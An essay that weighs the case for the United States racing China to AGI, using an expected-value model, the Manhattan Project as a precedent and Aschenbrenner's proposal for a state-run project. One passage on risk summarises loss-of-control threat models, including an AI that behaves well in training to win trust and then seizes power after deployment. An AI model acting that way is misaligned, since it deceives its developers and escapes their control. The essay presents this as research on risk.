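# Beating China to AGI: would an American or state-run project turn out better?

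## The argument for beating China to AGI

Many American politicians, officials and technology executives believe the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), President Donald Trump dismissed a call from AI executives to slow down, telling reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

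The outrace argument is that the United States should speed up AI development because China getting AGI first would be worse. It became prominent only in 2024, according to Mateusz, who examined it on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis. People had talked about an "AI race" for years before that, and the House Armed Services Committee recommended winning one in 2020, but it was seldom clear whether they meant ordinary economic competition or a contest for lasting power over other states. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that the difference matters because a race has a finishing line, whereas competition over GDP does not. If AGI only makes its first owner richer, others can catch up in time, so coming second is much less bad.

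### The terms of the debate

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The official American definition is similar. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI as systems that are as good as humans or better. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, is looser, requiring only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are stricter, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A few writers think AGI has already arrived, which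 is much easier to defend under the loose definition than the strict one.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. Much of the argument for outracing China uses the term AGI but is actually about superintelligence, since machines that only equal a capable person, even in large numbers, would not obviously let one country control the rest.

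The usual link between the two is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Once a system can do the work of an AI laboratory's researchers, the laboratory can run many copies of it, each thinking faster than a person. The copies build a better successor, which then does the same. How far this goes is in dispute. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many bullish researchers had grown sceptical of such a take-off. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that its early stages were arguably already visible in AI coding agents' role in AI engineering.

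Alignment is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails, the result may be loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such systems as operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". An aligned system serves whoever built it, good or bad, so who wins would matter just as much if alignment were solved, and might matter more.

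The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in 2014 and spoke of "complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely go that far in public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. That seems hasty in Amodei's case, because he acknowledged that the advantage might be only temporary and wanted to use it to bargain, offering a share in the benefits of AI.

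### Four premises

Spelled out, the outrace argument has four premises:

1. Being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage.
2. China is racing to AGI and could win.
3. A Chinese win would be worse than an American one.
4. Speeding up raises the chance of an American win by more than it raises the chance of catastrophe.

Advocates tend to argue for the first three assumptions and leave the last unstated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find four assumptions in the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and some other actor is racing or will race. None of these is about the dangers of hurrying. They grant all four for the sake of argument but still conclude that racing is a mistake, because of the risks it adds.

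Mateusz's formulation, the "race thesis", closes this gap. It rests on three narrower claims: that an AI able to give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to be the first to have that advantage, and that the United States can get there soon enough to justify the investment. The race thesis adds that the effort is America's best bet for having its values prevail "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction". This compares the effort with whatever else Washington might do, such as diplomacy, but is easily confused with a comparison between the United States and China. The difference matters because an arms race can leave the United States further ahead of China than when it started but worse off than if it had never raced.

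Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and some kinds are much easier to come by.

Whether being first brings a lasting advantage depends on how fast AI research compounds once AI does it, how quickly rivals copy or steal the results, and whether a technical lead can overcome defenses such as a nuclear deterrent. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China commission, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". Historical precedents are mixed. Drexel doubts the case for breakaway dominance but offers two precedents for it, the spread of British institutions through the industrial revolution and the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. Mateusz adds that a much stronger country may still be unable to impose its will, as the United States was in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Nobody has observed a country with AGI, so the evidence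 consists of analogies and forecasts. In August 2026, CNAS wrote that the effect of AGI on US–China competition had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

The premise that China is racing and could win is the easiest to study with ordinary research, because analysts can read Chinese policy documents, count chips and test Chinese models. It makes one claim about intention and another about ability, and only one of them may be true. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. But Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A company's goals are weak evidence of the state's, but if Chinese developers trail by only months, as Drexel thinks, a Chinese company could reach AGI first even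 if Beijing never decided to race.

Advocates often add that China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a table of payoffs. If both countries hold back, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the conclusion depends on ranking a mutual race above holding back while the rival races. Someone who thinks that two hurried projects would probably produce an AI nobody controls may well reverse that ranking, which would make holding back the better response to a rival that races.

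The claim that a Chinese win would be worse is about governments, and the evidence for it is their record. Drexel describes people's fear of AI that carries the norms of a state which surveils its citizens and suppresses dissent, and whose regulations already require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". The claim also involves a value judgement that no record can settle, because one has to say for whom the outcome would be worse. It is close to obvious that it would be worse for American national security, since almost any state would rather hold a decisive advantage than face one. To argue that the world as a whole would be worse off, one must also believe, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the moral version of the argument, that liberal democracies would be substantially less likely to use that advantage for nefarious purposes.

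The evidence is thinnest for the premise that speeding up is worth its risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects the technical part of this evidence, which consists of threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In one, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a system behaves well in training to win its developers' trust and seizes power after they deploy it. In another, by Anthony Aguirre, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Surveys are the other main source. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% likelihood of catastrophic outcomes. On this basis, they put the risk of racing to superintelligence at 15%.

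These figures show what people believe about the overall level of danger, but the premise depends on how much speed adds to it. Rendall and colleagues expect speed to add a lot, because a race shortens the time for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge a serious argument on their opponents' side, that alignment researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing the frontier would also slow safety work. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger. The other half of the premise is about strategy. If China responds to an American sprint with its own, the United States may gain very little extra chance of winning.

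### The choice as a formula

A simple calculation helps to show how these premises bear on each other. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *p* be the chance that the United States is first, and *c* the chance that the winner, whichever country it is, loses control. *U* is the value of an outcome in which the United States wins and keeps control, *C* the value of the same with China. A loss of control has value 0. Then:

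**Expected value = (1 − c) × [pU + (1 − p)C]**

The term in brackets is the expected value of the race if someone wins it safely, and the factor in front is the probability that it ends safely. If *U* is 1 and *C* is 0.5, a Chinese win is half as good as an American one. With a 70% chance that the United States is first and a 10% risk of losing control, the term in brackets is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the whole expression is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

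Now suppose that racing lifts the American chance to 85%. The bracket rises to 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. If the risk stayed at 10%, racing would plainly be the better policy. But racing probably raises the risk, and the gain is gone once (1 − *c*) × 0.925 falls to 0.765, which happens at a *c* of about 17.3%. Below that ceiling racing pays, above it racing loses. The ceiling moves a great deal with the value that one puts on a Chinese win:

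| Value of a Chinese win (C) | Expected value without racing | Bracket with racing | Highest risk at which racing still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 48.6% |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 25.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.925 | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.985 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10.0% |

In every row, racing raises the chance of winning by the same 15 percentage points. For someone who thinks a Chinese win is as bad as a catastrophe (*C* = 0), that gain justifies almost 16 points of added risk. At *C* = 0.9, it justifies less than a point and a half. So "by more than" in the fourth premise can mean a plain comparison of percentages only for people who see almost no difference between a Chinese victory and the loss of human control.

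The debate over racing is therefore mostly about *C* and how much racing raises *c*. Two people can agree on the American lead, Chinese intentions and the present level of danger and still disagree about whether to race.

What is a sensible value for *C*? The top row of the table reflects the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", and there officials would accept nearly an even chance of losing control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the slogan in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and warn that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control sooner than lag behind a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models defeat by a rival state and destruction by AI as equally bad, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans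 to destruction by machines. That preference puts *C* above 0 but doesn't establish how far above, and the answer may be very different for a Taiwanese or a Uyghur than for a Brazilian.

The score of zero for catastrophe can also be challenged, because the gap between a Chinese victory and extinction is arguably much larger than the gap between an American victory and a Chinese one. In Roussel and colleagues' own model, the harm from losing control can exceed the whole benefit of winning. In the example with *C* = 0.5, scoring catastrophe at −1 lowers the ceiling from 17.3% to about 13.5%. Scoring it at −10 lowers the ceiling to about 10.6%, which leaves almost no room for extra risk.

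They also assume that a state that pauses avoids the danger altogether, while one that races faces a 15% risk. With these figures in the formula, and the same chances of an American win (85% with racing, 70% with a pause), racing is worth 0.786 and pausing 0.85 when *C* is 0.5. Racing is better only if *C* is below about 0.13. An advocate of racing would object that a pause might lower the chance of an American win by far more than 15 points. That is a reasonable objection, since a pause that only one side keeps differs from one that both keep.

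China's reaction affects *p*. If Beijing speeds up and America's chance of reaching AGI first rises to only 75% instead of 85%, the ceiling in the middle row drops to about 12.6%. If China's reaction completely offsets the American effort, that effort has no benefit to weigh against the added danger.

The formula is crude in other ways. It uses the same *c* for both countries, though one argument for an American win is that American companies take more care. It also leaves out the possibility of war, a draw, or an outcome in which several states have AGI and none dominates. A fuller model would need to include all of this, but it would still depend on the two quantities people disagree about.

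### Leading, speeding up and nationalising

"Beating China" can refer to three separate claims: that the United States should lead, that it should go faster, and that the state should run the project. People often conflate these claims and treat an argument for one as an argument for the others.

Thinking that *U* is greater than *C* is enough reason to want the United States to lead. People who want this can also want guardrails. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that he wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and also that the country must not lose its edge over China. Going faster is only one way to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the case for racing yields two priorities, to avoid slowing oneself down and to slow one's competitors. Limits on chip sales to China serve the second, and could in principle raise *p* without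 speeding up American laboratories. Amodei has long wanted a coalition of democracies to be ahead, and in September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

The argument for going faster has to estimate how much speed adds to the chance of winning and how much it adds to the chance of disaster, and show that the gain outweighs the added risk. Even a strong preference for American leadership doesn't establish that. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic's public case contains a related confusion, because it merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage. The more dangerous AI looks, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more reason China has to regard American laboratories as part of a national security project.

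Nationalisation means the state taking ownership or control of AI companies. In "soft" nationalisation, the state gets control through contracts, security rules and legal orders without owning anything. The line between soft and "hard" nationalisation is blurry. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts government equity stakes as soft and only outright ownership as hard. The Cairo Review describes a continuum from reporting duties to formal seizure.

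Support for nationalisation does not match the divisions in the China debate. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, yet David Sacks, its former AI czar, opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for 50% government ownership of AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune*, while Trump himself hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Ackerman (2026), by contrast, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take them over because oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction, a reason that does not depend on wanting to beat China.

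A state project would need a separate assessment, since it could change every term in the formula except perhaps *C*. It might raise *p* by pooling talent and chips, or lower it through bureaucracy. Better security and less commercial pressure might reduce *c*. But a state project could also reduce *U* if it put AGI into the hands of a few officials whom nobody could check. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that this danger lowers *U* from 1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes. With *C* at 0.5, the expected value falls from 0.765 to 0.702. The project would have to cut the risk of losing control from 10% to about 1.9% to make up the difference.

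## The atomic bomb project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual model for a state-run race to AGI. In 2024, the U.S.-China commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The precedent is useful because historians now know what the feared rival was doing, which nobody in Washington knew at the time.

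### From a letter to an industry

In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. If each split frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the reaction grows exponentially, and several physicists realized within weeks that this might make a bomb possible. The German war office started a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939. That August, the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, and it reached the White House in October. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), the Einstein letters pointed to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a nuclear physicist with close ties to the German government, as a reason to fear that Germany was already at work.

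It took three years for this fear to lead to a crash programme. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) recounts how a badly run, poorly funded committee held the American effort back. Its head filed away a British report on the latest theory without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped to persuade Washington to act. General Leslie Groves took charge for the army in September 1942. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

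The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Many people quit and had to be replaced, so the total number who worked on it was far higher. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates the total at about half a million, or one American in 250. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP. The total cost equaled only about nine days of American war spending. Scientific work took just 8% of the money, and most of the rest went on building and running plants. Nobody knew which method of separating bomb-grade uranium would work, so Groves's engineers pursued several at once. They also developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel, and finished the first of each within three days of each other.

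Almost all of the 125,310 people counted worked for contractors. The government set the goal and paid for the plants, but private companies built and ran them. The project is therefore a stronger precedent for state control of an industrial effort than for the state doing the work itself.

### The German programme

The Allies knew very little about the German atomic programme. Ord finds it surprising that they spied on it so little, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. Groves took over atomic intelligence only in 1943, and his Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe, began work that December.

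By then the race was largely imaginary, because the German authorities had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb in 1942, the same year the United States committed to one. German physicists continued on a small scale and made serious mistakes. They measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. They first tried the most efficient reactor layout in February 1945, more than five years after Szilard had thought of it.

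Alsos found the proof in Strasbourg, which its advance party entered on 25 November 1944. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history based on the project's archives, reports that von Weizsäcker had fled, but he and his colleagues had left letters and papers behind. These showed that as late as August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun their reactor work and had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that there was no need to risk heavier casualties to end the war before a German bomb appeared. Groves was more guarded, writing in March 1945 that the evidence "tends to confirm our conclusion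 that the Germans are now behind us".

When Alsos reached Strasbourg, the first American test was still eight months away, as Goudsmit pointed out in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Work on the bomb continued regardless. Goudsmit expected Alsos to disband and told his wife he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission got more staff and a new purpose of keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands.

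Groves may have seen the Soviet Union as the target all along. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls him saying over dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. He asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

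Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they stayed because they were curious whether the theory would prove right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, but it differed from the original fear of a German bomb, since American intelligence did not consider Japan capable of building one. Security officers forbade Rotblat, the one scientist who left because of the news about Germany, to discuss his motives, so he could not argue the point with his colleagues.

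Project scientists organised protests only when the bomb was nearly ready, and these were about how it would be used. The Franck Report, which a group of them signed before the first test, urged demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited area, according to Info Nexus' *How the Manhattan Project Built the First Atomic Bomb*. In July 1945, Szilard, whose letter had started the project, organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Neither stopped the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

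### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The project also faced a low-probability risk to everyone on Earth. During the war, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy, heating the surrounding air and making more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

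The fire spreads only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than fast-moving electrons lose it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. For instance, they assumed that practically every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, and that all the energy released would stay where it was produced.

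Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The abstract, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls it "disquieting" that the ratio of losses to gains shrinks to only about 1.6 as the temperature rises, but the fire goes out at any ratio above 1. Reaching the most dangerous temperatures over a large enough volume of air would also have required bombs far bigger than any then planned, and electrons passing energy to light would have cooled the air faster still.

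The physicists correctly judged the risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a 1979 study at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled it out altogether. Their process is less reassuring, because the people who wanted the test to go ahead also checked whether it was safe, in secret and against a wartime deadline. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, later found no evidence that they had ever put the question to civilian leaders. The fullest surviving calculation dates from a year after the test of 16 July 1945, and it describes its own argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when he saw the flash.

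Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, immediately dismissed the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Arthur Compton reportedly took it more seriously and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Later retellings put the chance of ignition at three in a million. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to a race to superintelligence is 50,000 times as high, though neither number was measured.

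### Espionage and the American monopoly

Secrecy kept project scientists from talking to one another but did not stop the Soviet Union from learning about their work. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943, spies corrected this mistake and also told them that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Soviet scientists also learned from the precautions themselves. They noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the physics journals. After the war, they compared two editions of an official American report sentence by sentence, and a deleted line alerted them to an important problem with reactors.

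Ord argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work. Governments had hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might be impossible, until Hiroshima showed that it was possible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once, and eventually employed about 600,000 people, according to estimates that Wellerstein cites. Any crash programme that uses its result also reveals that the result is possible.

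The American monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The consensus among American experts had been that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953. Houghton blames an intelligence effort that collected information piecemeal and filled the gaps with speculation. American experts had earlier made the opposite mistake about Germany, believing it was ahead when it was far behind. Both errors are reasons to be cautious about confident estimates of China's position in a race for AGI.

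The United States did not use the atomic bomb again after Japan surrendered, although it still had a monopoly. It neither attacked the Soviet Union nor forced it to disarm, and Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air. Drexel's precedent for breakaway dominance therefore produced nothing like a decisive strategic advantage. Restraint was part of the reason, but the United States also had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. So the monopoly does not show what a government would do with a lead that it could use easily and without fear of retaliation.

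### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for international control. Early in 1946, a group under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's nuclear materials. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present it, added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. On 14 June he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

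The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. Under the plan, other countries would accept intrusive inspections first, and the United States would give up its bombs later, once the system worked. The essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says the Soviets saw this American commitment as "a pinky promise". Moscow wanted the weapons banned before inspections began, which would have required the Americans to give up their advantage before they could check anything. Each proposal left one side exposed during the transition. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN commission closed in 1952.

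Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". They also expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful part. Soviet espionage had made the American offer less attractive, because Stalin already knew how to pursue a bomb and did not need American permission to build one. Amodei's idea of using a lead in AI to bargain with rivals would face a similar difficulty, because a rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept permanent terms.

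### The lessons each side draws

Advocates of outracing China see the project as evidence that a democracy can start late, overtake a dictatorship and then hold a terrible weapon for four years without conquering anyone. They can also defend the 1942 decision based on what people knew then. Assuming that a Nazi bomb would have been close to the worst outcome imaginable and that hurrying added only a tiny risk, even a small chance that Germany would get there first justified the effort.

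Critics of racing reply that this justifies starting the project, and perhaps continuing it until November 1944, but does not explain why nobody reconsidered it when its original reason disappeared. By then plants, budgets and careers depended on the project, and the United States was still fighting Japan and had begun to worry about the Soviet Union. The project also helped the Soviet Union by proving that a bomb was feasible and by giving Soviet spies information to steal.

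The critics are right that the project outlived its cause, but the stronger practical lesson is about intelligence-gathering. Goudsmit joked that the United States might have spent more on Alsos than Germany spent on its whole bomb project, but Alsos was very cheap compared with the American bomb programme. An earlier mission like it might have changed what Washington believed about the race. The case for restraint after victory is weaker because there were so few bombs.

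### Where the analogy breaks

A bomb has no goals of its own, so Groves's engineers had to worry about theft, accidents and misuse, but not about a weapon that resisted its owners. The defence of the 1942 decision depends on this, because its premise is that hurrying added only a tiny risk. Critics of racing reject that premise in the case of AGI.

Physicists could also answer the atmospheric question on paper before the test. They knew which reactions to consider and could deliberately overstate the danger in their calculations. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that AI developers have "little to no understanding of how these systems function", which rules out any comparable calculation for superintelligence. They rate an American national project as low-risk for misuse by outsiders but high-risk for loss of control and war. These ratings are the judgements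 of two researchers who favour an international halt, and another team might well rate the project differently.

Finally, the state created the atomic bomb industry and was its only customer, whereas companies build AI, mostly for a market, and already have commercial reasons to hurry. In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would avoid an arms race because it was not a weapon and the world was not on the brink of total war. Calls for an AGI Manhattan Project began only two years later. A government that launched one would have to take over or outbid existing companies, whose business depends on releasing models to customers, which also lets competitors study them.

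## The 2024 calls for a government AGI programme

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that argued for a government AGI project. He expected AI companies to join it more or less voluntarily. That November, the U.S.-China commission recommended an AGI programme to Congress. Its proposal carried more official weight than Aschenbrenner's but was argued in much less detail.

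### Aschenbrenner's case

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part of the essay about China, Aschenbrenner begins by imagining that superintelligence supplies billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

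The arithmetic is roughly right. If a century of progress takes ten years, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the Gulf War gap. But a two-month lead would be worth only about 20 months, which is hardly decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough, but only if AI research accelerates so sharply that a few months separate human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. For two months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 120 times its normal speed instead of ten.

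The comparison also overstates the leader's advantage because the coalition had already built its equipment and trained with it, whereas a lead in superintelligence begins in the laboratory. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear-armed country before that country could launch its weapons. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and tiny drones could get in undetected and sabotage weapons on the ground. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies shot down about 99% of some 300 missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same rate would still let about three through.

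A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that stealing it would be easy. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are just a large file. An employee could explain the main ideas behind a new training method in an hour-long call. He reckons that by the time of AGI, such algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times the computing power. American export controls, by comparison, raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

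In 2024, thousands of AI lab employees had access to the most important secrets, and the labs did almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance of withstanding a priority operation by the most capable states. In his worst scenario, China steals a model that can do AI research just as recursive self-improvement takes off. China could then run the process itself, and the American lead would vanish.

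Companies could fix part of this themselves, since quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that would be just as easy to give away. But Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10%. Such a project would mean data centres with no outside connection, research in sealed rooms, constant monitoring of staff and prison for leakers. Some object that this would slow American laboratories, but he replies that it is better to keep 90% of their speed as a national advantage than to share everything with China.

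The slowdown from tighter security may be more than 10%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on LessWrong, says frontier companies are at least several years away from security that could keep out a determined state, and warns that many people badly underestimate how much such measures would slow research, including safety research. Experts do not agree on what measures would be enough. Government control would not solve the problem either, because much of the equipment in American data centres comes through supply chains that China could tamper with, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving them to the United States would take years.

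Unlike many advocates of racing, Aschenbrenner also makes an argument about safety. He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous period. With two years, it could pause for six months to check its systems, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He considers a treaty before that point fanciful, because either side could gain a huge advantage by breaking it. He therefore wants speed partly so that the United States can slow down later, which helps only if the government uses its lead that way.

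### The Project

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner combines these arguments and predicts that the state will take charge. He calls it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence, comparing it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He warns that a chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, whereas AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He also doubts that regulation could keep up, because someone would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run over an ambiguous warning sign, perhaps amid reports that China had stolen the model's weights.

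Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be a soft nationalisation, at least at first. It would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, so researchers would not need to be on the military payroll. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which Roosevelt hid even from his vice-president, the Project would have some congressional oversight, and Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

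He presents all this mainly as a forecast. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when Washington ignored Covid until it no longer could and then appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse, and that if the state is going to step in anyway, it should do so early.

Two and a half years later, it is possible to check some of his dates:

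| Forecast | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Has happened in mathematics and programming |
| China obtains key AGI breakthroughs through leaks | By mid-2026 | Unknown |
| Washington turns sombre and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly |
| AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027–28 | Already happening |
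| A government project is under way | 2027–28 | No sign of one yet |
| Runaway self-improvement, then superintelligence | 2028–29, then 2030 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on technology than on politics. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* similarly finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected a security clampdown, but Washington made commercial deals and loosened export controls. Some politicians now want public ownership of AI companies, but the president has dismissed the industry's own call to slow down, and the leading companies remain separate competitors. Aschenbrenner's predicted date for a government project has not passed, so he could still be right, especially if Washington reacts as abruptly as it did to Covid.

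Outsiders cannot check the forecast about leaks, because a successful theft would probably stay secret. Chinese laboratories are close behind, but published research and their own talent could explain that just as well as spying.

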